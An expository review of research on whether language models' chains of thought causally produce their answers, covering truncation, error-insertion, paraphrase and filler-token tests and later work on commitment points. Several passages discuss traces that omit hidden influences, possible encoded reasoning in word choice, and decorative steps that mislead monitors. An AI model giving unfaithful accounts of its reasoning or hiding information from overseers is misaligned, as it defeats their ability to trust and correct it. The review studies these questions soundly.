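# Whether the reasoning traces of language models causally produce their final answers

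## What it means for a trace to produce an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models respond to a question by writing out some working before they answer. Researchers call everything the model writes between the question and the final answer a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. On many kinds of question, models are right more often when they write a trace, and the trace usually reads like an argument for the final answer. The model may have reached the answer through that argument, or it might have given the same answer without it. Researchers have spent several years running experiments to find out which.

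### How a model writes

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one cycle it takes in all the text so far and puts out a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next cycle on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion. If S₀ is the question and M is one cycle of the model, then

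Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means joining the new token onto the end. Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. (Working systems do store internal values to save time, but those hold nothing the model could not compute afresh from the tokens.)

Levy and colleagues compare a language model generating a trace to a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. Writing down intermediate results would help this person, but they might also do several sums in their head and write only the last, or use abbreviations that nobody else would read correctly. Because each cycle allows only a bounded amount of computation, there is good reason to think that a trace can help with a problem too big for one cycle. This reason doesn't apply to a problem that fits into one cycle.

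The older way to get a trace is to ask for one, with examples of worked solutions or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected traces this way in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and those traces averaged four sentences. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long trace before answering without being asked, because their developers have trained them to do so, usually by reinforcement learning. Many of these models separate the trace from the answer with special tags, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. Some then write a second, shorter explanation before the final answer, which is also part of the trace in the sense above.

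Training affects what we can expect a trace to contain. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer whatever the trace contains, so, as Levy and colleagues point out, it places no particular constraint on the trace as long as the trace serves the answer. This could be a reason to expect traces that help the model reach the answer, traces that a human reader will misunderstand, or both.

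### The direct path

When a model writes its answer, it can draw on both the question and the trace. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlation or Causation* that any token in this kind of model can depend on any token to its left, so the question can affect the answer by two routes. It can shape the trace, which then shapes the answer, or it can determine the answer without passing through the written trace, which is the direct path. A model that uses only the direct path could still write a sensible trace, because the same question that determines the answer also prompts the trace. The trace comes before the answer whichever route the model uses, so, as Lanham and colleagues write, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

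Fu and colleagues sort the possibilities into four structures:

- In a causal chain, the answer depends on the trace, and on the question only by way of the trace.
- In a common cause, the question drives both the trace and the answer, and the trace is idle.
- In a full connection, both routes are active.
- In isolation, neither a biased question nor a scrambled trace moves the answer, which Fu and colleagues interpret as something like memorisation.

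They concede that all language models are fully connected to some extent, so experiments measure how much each route influences the answer. *CASE* (2026) defines a faithful model as one that follows the strict causal chain. The model's internal states for the words of the trace also depend on the question, so they can hold information about the question that the words do not express. *CASE* counts the effect of this information as influence through the trace, but someone interested only in the words could reasonably count it as part of the direct path.

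### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard way to divide an influence between two routes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference it makes when patients take aspirin as they normally would. Its direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Its indirect effect is the difference made by giving patients who are not on the drug as much aspirin as each would have taken on it.

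With patients this last quantity is hard to measure, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. A language model is a far more convenient subject: an experimenter can run it again on any combination of question and trace. Take a question Q₀ with its trace T₀, and an altered question Q₁ with its trace T₁. Let P(Q, T) be the probability that the model gives some particular answer when it has question Q and trace T before it. Then:

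- total effect = P(Q₁, T₁) − P(Q₀, T₀)
- direct effect = P(Q₁, T₀) − P(Q₀, T₀)
- indirect effect = P(Q₀, T₁) − P(Q₀, T₀)

Two invented cases show how much these can differ. In the first, Q₀ asks how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24, and Q₁ asks the same about 18 boxes. Each trace contains the multiplication, and the answer of interest is 432, the correct answer to Q₁. In the second, Q₀ asks for the capital of Australia and Q₁ for the capital of New Zealand. Each trace contains a few facts about the country and its seat of government, and the answer of interest is Wellington.

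| | Pencils: probability of "432" | Capitals: probability of "Wellington" |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, original trace | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| New question, new trace | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| New question, original trace | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Original question, new trace | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| **Total effect** | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| **Direct effect** | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| **Indirect effect** | 0.86 | 0.03 |

In the pencil problem, the question affects the answer mostly through the trace. If the model is given the trace about 18 boxes, it usually answers 432, even though the question mentions 17. Almost none of the effect goes through the trace in the capitals example, where the model answers "Wellington" to the New Zealand question even after a trace about Canberra. Someone who saw only the ordinary outputs would find a reasonable trace and a correct answer in both cases.

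The direct and indirect effects in the table do not quite add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that they are guaranteed to do so only in linear systems, and that the gap can be large. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin use held at its untreated level, which is none. The indirect effect is also zero if aspirin alone does nothing, yet the patient recovers when treated. A model that gave a certain answer only when the question and trace agreed would behave the same way, so a small indirect effect is weaker evidence than it looks that the trace does not affect the answer.

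*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of crossing on real models. For example, one question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and an altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. The model is then given one version of the question with the trace from the other. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, substituting the wrong trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while substituting the wrong question lowered it by 1 point. For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the two models were given the same problems, so the task alone cannot determine how much a trace affects the answer.

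### Dependence, steps and reporting

People who ask whether a trace is "real" reasoning may be asking any of three questions. One is whether the answer causally depends on the trace as a whole, meaning that the answer would change or become less likely if the trace were suitably different. A trace is load-bearing if the answer depends on it in this way. The pencil trace is load-bearing, unlike the capitals trace.

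Another question is which steps the answer depends on. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide a given trace into units and estimate how much each unit contributes to the probability of what comes later. When *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered one step at a time, models could still recover the correct answer even when that step was important. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since other steps contain much of the same information. An answer can therefore depend heavily on the trace as a whole without depending heavily on any single step.

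Whether a trace reports everything that influenced the answer is a question of faithfulness, which is how accurately the trace represents the process that produced the answer. Causal dependence is only one part of faithfulness. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is computed from all the earlier ones. A program that computes 42 needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 first. The result depends on all of those numbers, but they do not show what the program did with them.

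Experiments with hints also show that a language model's trace can transmit an influence it never mentions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added a hint to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the model switched to the hinted option, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint, and a common test would mark all of these as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then placed such traces under the original question, without the hint. For the professor hint, the traces had a statistically significant effect on the probability of the hinted option in all three of the small models they first tested. However, the automatic judge that looked for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of these traces may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests on traces that contained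 none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Zaman and Srivastava prefer to call a trace that omits an influence incomplete rather than unfaithful. That seems right if the trace leaves out only one influence and is otherwise accurate, but the omission is still a problem for anyone who reads traces to catch hidden influences. A trace might also be faithful without producing the answer. Lanham and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning the model produces after its conclusion is effectively fixed, and they allow that it might still be faithful, just as a person can accurately describe how they made an earlier decision. They also say they have no independent view of the model's internal process to compare a trace with, which is why experimenters so often measure how much the answer depends on the trace and infer faithfulness from that.

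### Writing a trace and reading one

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the probability of an answer into two factors: the probability that the model writes a certain trace given the question, and the probability that it gives the answer given both the question and that trace. Most experiments study the second factor by giving the model a finished trace, often altered, and recording its answer. They test how the model reads a trace and don't show what happened while the model was writing it.

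The effect of editing a trace can overstate or understate how much the reasoning contributed to the answer. Lanham and colleagues observe that traces almost always state the answer in their last steps. Suppose that a model settles on its answer at once, writes a justification that ends in that answer, and then copies the answer from the end. An experimenter who swaps in a trace with a different ending will see the answer change and may conclude that the reasoning produced it. If the trace in the pencil example ends with "432", copying alone could explain the 0.88. A model may also disregard an edit because it would not have written the edited text itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten edits to a trace had effects close to zero in cases where steps rewritten by the model had much larger effects. Letting the model continue the trace after a change, instead of demanding an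 answer immediately, brings an experiment closer to testing how writing the trace affects the answer.

Whether traces produce answers also bears on whether models are rational agents, which act for reasons. Philosophers disagree about what acting for a reason requires, but if a stated reason made no difference to what an agent did, it is hard to call it the reason the agent did it. If traces don't affect answers, then models give reasons without acting on them, even when the reasons are good.

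There are three main views of how traces relate to answers. The first is that the answer is already settled before much of the trace is written, so that part comes too late to matter. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) reports this of the later steps in many traces. The second is that the model computes its answer through the intermediate results it writes in the trace, and would do worse without them. The third is that the trace affects the answer through something other than its reasoning, such as the additional computation that extra tokens allow. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives this view some support, since it found that training on traces improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems even as a smaller share of the correct answers had valid derivations.

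## The original tests: cutting, corrupting, rewording and blanking the trace

Most experiments on whether traces affect answers use methods that Lanham and colleagues, almost all at the AI company Anthropic, set out in 2023. They altered traces in four ways and recorded what happened to the answers. Their main model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. Newer models replaced it long ago, so its results are poor evidence about current ones, but the methods are still in use. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two of the four tests to score reasoning models.

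The tests target three ways a trace could mislead someone who reads it as an account of how the model reached its answer. The answer may already be fixed when the model writes the trace, the trace may help only because extra tokens allow extra computation, or the model may store useful information in its choice of words, where a human reader would not see it. Lanham and colleagues call their approach "defense-in-depth". They do not think any single test could establish that a trace is faithful, but each could provide evidence against one kind of failure.

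### The questions and the traces

The questions came from eight multiple-choice tests on which Lanham and colleagues expected reasoning to help. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service examination. ARC (in an easy and a challenging version) and OpenBookQA cover school science. MMLU contains questions from examinations in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the best continuation of a short text.

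One AQuA question is about an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to say what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four, and the options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. Its trace had four sentences:

1. 30% of Huhulians own at least one television.
2. Of those, 24% own at least four.
3. So 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four.
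4. The correct answer is option D.

Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces like this for every question, with some randomness so that the traces differed. After each trace, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each option's letter. They then split the traces into sentences. 89% of the traces had three to six sentences.

### Cutting the trace short

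In the truncation test, the experimenter deletes the end of the trace and makes the model answer without writing any more reasoning. With the television question, the model answers after no sentences, after the first, after the first two, and so on. Lanham and colleagues then check whether each answer matches the one the model gave after the complete trace, regardless of whether that answer was correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore counts as unaffected by the truncation.

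The first two sentences of the television trace only restate the question. If the model answers after those, it still has to do the multiplication without writing it down. After the third sentence, it only has to find 7.2% among the options. If the model needs the written multiplication, it should reach its final answer late in the trace rather than early. On AQuA as a whole, the model seldom matched its eventual answer until the last two sentences.

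To summarise such results in one number, Lanham and colleagues plot the rate of matching answers against the share of the trace the model has seen, and measure the area between this curve and a line at 100%. They call this the area over the curve. A companion paper, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gives a rule for approximating it. If mₖ is the rate of matching after k of n sentences, and gₖ = 1 − mₖ is the shortfall, then

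score = (1/n) × [(g₀ + g₁)/2 + (g₁ + g₂)/2 + … + (gₙ₋₁ + gₙ)/2]

Here are some invented figures for a four-sentence trace like the one about televisions:

| Sentences kept | Chance of the original answer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The averages of neighbouring shortfalls are 0.575, 0.525, 0.275 and 0.025. They add up to 1.40, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.35. For a whole task, Lanham and colleagues compute a score for each length of trace and average the scores, weighting each by how common that length is.

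A score of 0 means that the model gives its final answer from the start and never changes it. In practice a score can't reach 1, partly because some early answers match by luck. A model that guessed at random among five options until it saw the last of four sentences would score only 0.70. AQuA's score of 0.44 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The score also depends on where in the trace the important step comes. Suppose the first sentence raised the chance of the original answer from 0.40 to 1.00, and it stayed there. The trace as a whole would matter as much as in the table, but the score would be 0.075 instead of 0.35. Sivakumaran and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that most of the reasoning is rationalisation after the fact. That may be true of the later sentences, but it isn't a safe conclusion about the whole trace. They also count correct answers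 instead of matches with the original, so a question the model gets wrong with or without its trace can raise the score.

### Inserting a mistake

Error insertion replaces part of the reasoning with something false. To generate the errors, Lanham and colleagues used a version of their model without the human-feedback training. They gave it a question and one sentence from the original model's trace, and asked it to rewrite the sentence with at least one mistake. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a sentence defining pro bono work as voluntary and unpaid is changed to define it as legally required. The original model then received its own trace up to that point, ending with the false sentence, and wrote a new continuation before answering.

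In the television trace, the second sentence was changed to say that 20% of television owners have four or more. The model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not an option, and chose C, 4.67%. The mistake therefore carried through the arithmetic into the answer, even though the correct figure of 24% was still in the question.

If the answer changes like this, the model is probably not ignoring its trace. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, partly because a model can follow a corrupted trace and still reach its original answer. Lanham and colleagues present this example as a case of the model picking the option closest to a result that isn't on the list, which they say it often does. But 7.2% (option D) is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to D, and the test would have recorded no change even though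 the false sentence had altered the whole calculation. Some of the supposed mistakes were also not mistakes, since Lanham and colleagues estimate only that at least 80% were plausible ones. Both problems would make the test understate how much the answer depends on the trace.

Another problem has the opposite effect, inflating the error-insertion scores. The model rewrites the rest of the trace with some randomness, so its answer will sometimes change even if the inserted sentence makes no difference. The scores do not subtract this chance variation, which could partly explain why they are higher than the truncation scores on all eight tasks, by between 0.05 and 0.11. A more interesting explanation is that a false sentence pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while a missing sentence still lets it work out the right one. An experimenter could separate the two by regenerating the rest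 of the trace after an unaltered sentence and measuring how often the answer changes.

### Results by task

The two tests rank the tasks almost identically, although the scores themselves vary enormously:

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain (points) | Truncation score | Error-insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
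| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answers with and without the full trace differed more than 60% of the time. On the three school-science tests, they differed less than 10% of the time. How often the trace changed this model's answer therefore depended on the task.

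Answers did not always depend most on the trace where it helped most. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only about one point, yet LogiQA ranks second for dependence on both tests. On HellaSwag, the trace lowered accuracy, but the answers depended on it at least as much as they did on MMLU, where it helped.

A trace can change many answers while barely changing accuracy, because accuracy gain is a net figure. For example, a model might answer 42 of 100 logic questions correctly without a trace. Writing a trace might then correct 14 wrong answers, spoil 13 right ones and replace 13 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Accuracy would rise by only one point, to 43%, but 40 answers would have changed. The gain or loss in accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that change, so a large gain is good evidence that the answers depend on the trace, while a gain near zero is consistent with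 a great deal of dependence or none. A trace that leads the model to a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided has still produced that answer.

Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between truncation scores and accuracy gains. The correlation depends heavily on AQuA, which ranks first on both measures. It is about 0.7 across all eight tasks in the table, but about −0.1 without AQuA. Eight tasks are too few to settle the general relationship, but they do show that experimenters can't use accuracy gain in place of measuring dependence.

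One possible reason AQuA and LogiQA stand out is that both require logical reasoning, which may give the model a clearer cue that its answer should follow from the trace. Another is that the model does worst on these two tasks without a trace. Lanham and colleagues find the second explanation more plausible, partly because they saw less dependence on the trace for easier addition problems and, on most tasks, for larger models.

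### Rewording the trace

If truncation and error insertion both change the answer, the trace affects the answer, but perhaps not through its apparent meaning. A model could in principle encode information in punctuation or word choice and use that information when it answers. Lanham and colleagues thought that training might encourage this if it rewarded correct answers and favoured short ones, or if it discouraged some kinds of reasoning, which could lead the model to disguise them.

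The paraphrase test is meant to destroy any such code. A language model rewords the beginning of the trace, with instructions to keep exactly the same information. It isn't shown the question, so it is less likely to add reasoning that would help with the answer. The published example uses a different question, but the reworded television trace might begin "Three in ten Huhulians have one or more televisions." The original model then writes the rest of the trace and answers. Lanham and colleagues didn't have the end of the trace reworded, because a reworded statement of the answer would still give it away.

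*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary that accompanied the two Anthropic papers, points out that a changed answer is the warning sign in the rewording test. In the other three tests, the warning sign is an unchanged answer. On almost all tasks, accuracy after a reworded trace stayed close to accuracy after the original, however much of the trace was reworded. An additional check measured how often the model kept its original answer. If the wording carried a code, rewording more of the trace should destroy more of the message, and the rate of matching answers should stay flat or fall. For most tasks it rose, as one would expect if the meaning preserved in the reworded sentences was guiding the model back to the same conclusion. Six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA were a partial exception, with flatter curves over the early sentences.

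The rewording test is good evidence that information hidden in the trace's wording did not produce the accuracy gains, but most of that evidence comes from AQuA. On every other task the trace raised accuracy by less than five points or lowered it, so a paraphrase had little gain to remove. Hidden information might also survive rewording. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* notes that a paraphrase may change the text too little, or in a way the model can reverse. Later results are mixed. Anthropic found that a model lost almost no mathematical accuracy when trained on reworded traces, but von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that rewording lowered the accuracy of reasoning models.

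### Replacing the trace with dots

The filler test removes the trace's content altogether. Instead of four sentences about televisions, the model gets the question followed by a string of dots and must then pick an option. Lanham and colleagues started with no dots and added five tokens at a time until the string was as long as the longest of the 100 traces for that question. Each extra token gives the model extra computation before it answers, as a real trace would, but the dots contain no intermediate results. If a trace helps only by providing this computation, dots should help as well.

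Strings of dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the strings got longer, possibly because the model had rarely seen anything like them in training. AQuA is again the most informative case, because the real trace raised accuracy by 15 points while the dots gave no improvement.

The result rules out extra computation as the sole explanation for this model's gains. Extra computation may still have contributed alongside the words, since a model might be able to use the time it spends writing sentences without being able to use a row of dots. The result also covers only one generation of models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned that failures of this kind could not be extrapolated to larger models, and *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* reports that dots raised the accuracy of the much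 newer Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 50% on fairly easy competition mathematics.

### No independent view of the model's reasoning

A trace could pass all four tests and still misdescribe how the model got its answer. For example, the model might read the second sentence of the television trace, estimate that the result must be a little less than a quarter of 30%, and choose option D because 7.2% is the only option that fits. It might then write out an exact multiplication. Removing the second sentence or putting a mistake in it could change the answer. Paraphrasing the trace would not change the answer, and replacing the trace with dots would not help the model reach it. The multiplication would still be a false account of how the model chose D. For this sort of reason, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, describe such tests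 as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation is that they have no independent view of the model's reasoning, so they can't know whether they have considered every way a trace might fail to reflect it. They also mention, but did not test, the possibility that a trace improves answers by prompting the model to imitate a more careful writer, though they note that earlier researchers had found evidence against this. Nor can they say how much weight each test deserves, so if truncation suggests that a trace doesn't affect the answer and error insertion suggests that it does, the experiments don't settle which result to believe.

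One partial remedy is to build a trace that the model should rely on more and see whether the scores rise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model break each question into simpler ones, answer these separately without seeing the original question, and then answer the original question given the list of results. Inserting a mistake changed 33.6% of final answers with this method, compared with 9.6% for ordinary traces. The truncation score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 10.8 to 20.5, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. Both scores rose, as they should if the tests detect reliance on written reasoning. But the model could still see the original question when it gave its final answer, so it could have answered without using the list, and nobody knows what the true scores should have been.

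## The view that much of the trace follows an answer already settled

When Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, the answers to school-science questions hardly ever changed. Those traces were only a few sentences long. Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and researchers have since found that the answer often stops changing well before the end of these longer traces.

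On this view, the model has an answer at some point in the trace, and from then on it gives the same one whenever an experimenter interrupts it. It may still go on to write "wait", try a second method and conclude that the two agree. An experimenter can usually delete this apparent deliberation, or change some of the numbers in it, and get the same answer. Scalena and colleagues call this part of the trace epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call single steps decorative if they appear useful but have little influence, and warn that such steps can mislead people who monitor models by reading their traces.

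### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues studied three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. They tested the models on mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They cut each trace after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. At each cut, they recorded the model's answer and the probability it assigned to its final answer from the full trace.

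Suppose a question says that 21 pupils play chess, 56 play football and 7 play both, and asks how many play at least one of the two. A model might write a seven-sentence trace, with these invented results:

| Last sentence the model has written | Answer if interrupted | Probability of "70" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 77 | 0.10 |
| 1. 21 pupils play chess. | 77 | 0.10 |
| 2. 56 play football. | 77 | 0.12 |
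| 3. That makes 77. | 77 | 0.04 |
| 4. But 7 play both, so it is 77 − 7 = 70. | 70 | 0.97 |
| 5. Wait, let me check. | 70 | 0.95 |
| 6. 14 play only chess and 49 play only football. | 70 | 0.98 |
| 7. 14 + 49 + 7 = 70. | 70 | 0.99 |

The commitment boundary is at the fourth sentence. From that sentence on, the model gives its final answer whenever the trace is interrupted. Scalena and colleagues found that real traces often cross the boundary in a single step, as this example does. Before the boundary, interrupted models often gave answers other than their final one, sometimes with moderate confidence.

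The recorded probability covers only the answer's first token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 77 and 70 start with the same token, so a model about to write 77 would appear to have settled on 70. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with this problem, including more than half of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME 2025.

In the remaining traces, gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the question set. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on how hard the questions were. A reader could not find the boundary from the tone of the text, because sentences opening with words like "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before.

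The boundary's percentage depends partly on how much the model writes afterwards, so an early boundary doesn't necessarily mean that the model decides quickly. Another twenty sentences of checking in the trace about the pupils would move the boundary from 57% of the way through to 15%, even though the model would have found the answer in the same way. The figures for gemma-4-26B could therefore be low because the model tends to check at length.

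If the text after the boundary doesn't affect the answer, a model should be able to skip it. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the boundary from the model's internal activations, and stopped the trace there. On MATH-500, a cautious setting saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Some of that loss probably comes from the probe stopping traces too early, which it did more often on unfamiliar kinds of question.

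### How idle the later text is

Scalena and colleagues also corrupted some of the numbers in traces from AIME 2025. At a corruption rate of 20%, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered the part before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered the part after it. This is their most direct evidence that the first part, not the second, produces the answer.

Both halves of that conclusion need qualifying. The experiment included only traces that improved the model's output on questions it got wrong when it had to answer without one. This selection ensured that the text before the boundary had already changed the answer in every trace, so it isn't surprising that damaging that text matters. The selection also excluded every question the model could answer correctly without a trace. A whole trace is most likely to have no effect on the answer to those questions,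 so the results don't show how common such traces are.

At a corruption rate of 50%, changing what the model wrote after it had settled on an answer led to a different final answer in 28% of runs. The original text after that point may only have confirmed the answer, but the model's output could still depend on what was written there.

There is also a difference between the answer a model gives when interrupted and the answer it would reach if it carried on. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two. Let π be the probability that the model's answer is correct if it stops now, and Φ the probability that it will be correct if it continues. Then

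expected gain in accuracy from stopping = π − Φ

Truncation tests measure the answer a model would give if its reasoning stopped at a given point. To know whether that answer is settled, an experimenter also has to find out what happens when the model writes a different continuation. For example, two unfinished traces could each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer, while an immediate answer would have a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping early would then raise the chance of a right answer in the first trace but lower it in the second.

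Zhou and colleagues did this with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500. They found 379 points at which the model would have given the correct answer if interrupted, and had it write four new continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations ended in the correct answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. This is better evidence for a settled answer than truncation can provide, because the model was free to write four quite different endings and still nearly always reached the same answer.

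But another of their experiments shows that later reasoning can correct an error introduced earlier in the trace. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appears to notice an error and proposes a wrong answer. When they then forced the model to answer, it was right only 32% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it was right 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the inserted sentence.

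An ordinary trace would have had no damage to repair, and a truncation test would have counted the same kind of text as idle. The model could still have been checking, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. This result also suggests that the model might have recovered some of the answers lost in the number-corruption test if it had been free to go on writing.

Wrong answers seem to be much less settled than right ones. Zhou and colleagues interrupted the same unfinished traces at successive points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens and compared the resulting answers. Accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. For these traces, which tended to come from harder problems, the later text was producing correct answers that the model didn't have before.

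Later text can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted traces after every line, mostly in models that answer questions about images. The correct answer was often available before the model had written anything. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, their five models scored 80–83% without a trace, and writing one added at most 1.2 points. But on 4–8% of the questions, depending on the model, the correct answer was available at some point and the model finished with a wrong one, so the small overall gain doesn't mean the trace had no effect.

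Some of these early correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since checking after every line gives a model whose answer keeps changing many chances to hit the right option. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because models in their tests lost a correct answer on 24% of questions without a list of options, compared with 11% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Zhou and colleagues checked only every 512 tokens and found a lower rate, about 3.4%, on mathematics problems. Even that rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing after the first correct answer makes a difference.

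### Scoring one step at a time

Steps that don't affect the answer could occur anywhere in a trace, so Zhao and colleagues give each step its own True-Thinking Score instead of dividing the trace at a single boundary. They treat each sentence as a step and alter it by changing its numbers by up to 3, or delete it if it has none. They then make the model answer immediately after that step and measure the probability of A, the answer it gives after the complete trace.

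Because other steps may contain the same information, they test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too:

necessity = P(A | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(A | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(A | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(A | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

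The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer still counts as one the model used.

Take the last sentence of the trace about the pupils, "14 + 49 + 7 = 70". The altered version might be "15 + 47 + 8 = 72". Here are some invented probabilities that the model answers 70:

| Earlier sentences | Last sentence intact | Last sentence altered | Difference |
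|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The last sentence has a necessity of 0.02, because sentence 4 already contains the answer. Its sufficiency is 0.40, because it can partly make up for wrong numbers earlier on. Its score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21, which is fairly high for a sentence that would seem to contribute almost nothing under truncation.

Zhao and colleagues pay particular attention to steps that score 0.005 or less, meaning the two differences average at most half a percentage point. In the 2026 revision of their paper, these steps made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's traces on a set of mathematics problems. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer of these steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had more than the much smaller Nemotron model.

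Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model calculates that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", repeats the calculation with √2 to eight decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the check scored below 0.005. In an earlier version of the paper, about 12% of checking steps scored this low in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 21% in a smaller Nemotron model. By this measure, some of the steps where a model seems to reconsider have almost no effect on its answer, but most do affect it.

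Zhao and colleagues also found cases where the model ignored a correct check that could have prevented a wrong answer. When they altered the numbers before one of these low-scoring checks, the model answered incorrectly even though the check still contained the information it needed. They then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it processed the check. With the best choice of layer, this restored the correct answer in up to 52% of cases. The information in those checks was usable, so the model's failure to use it is reasonable evidence that it had been ignoring them. However, these models had to answer immediately, and the inserted-error experiment suggests that a model may recover if it can keep reasoning.

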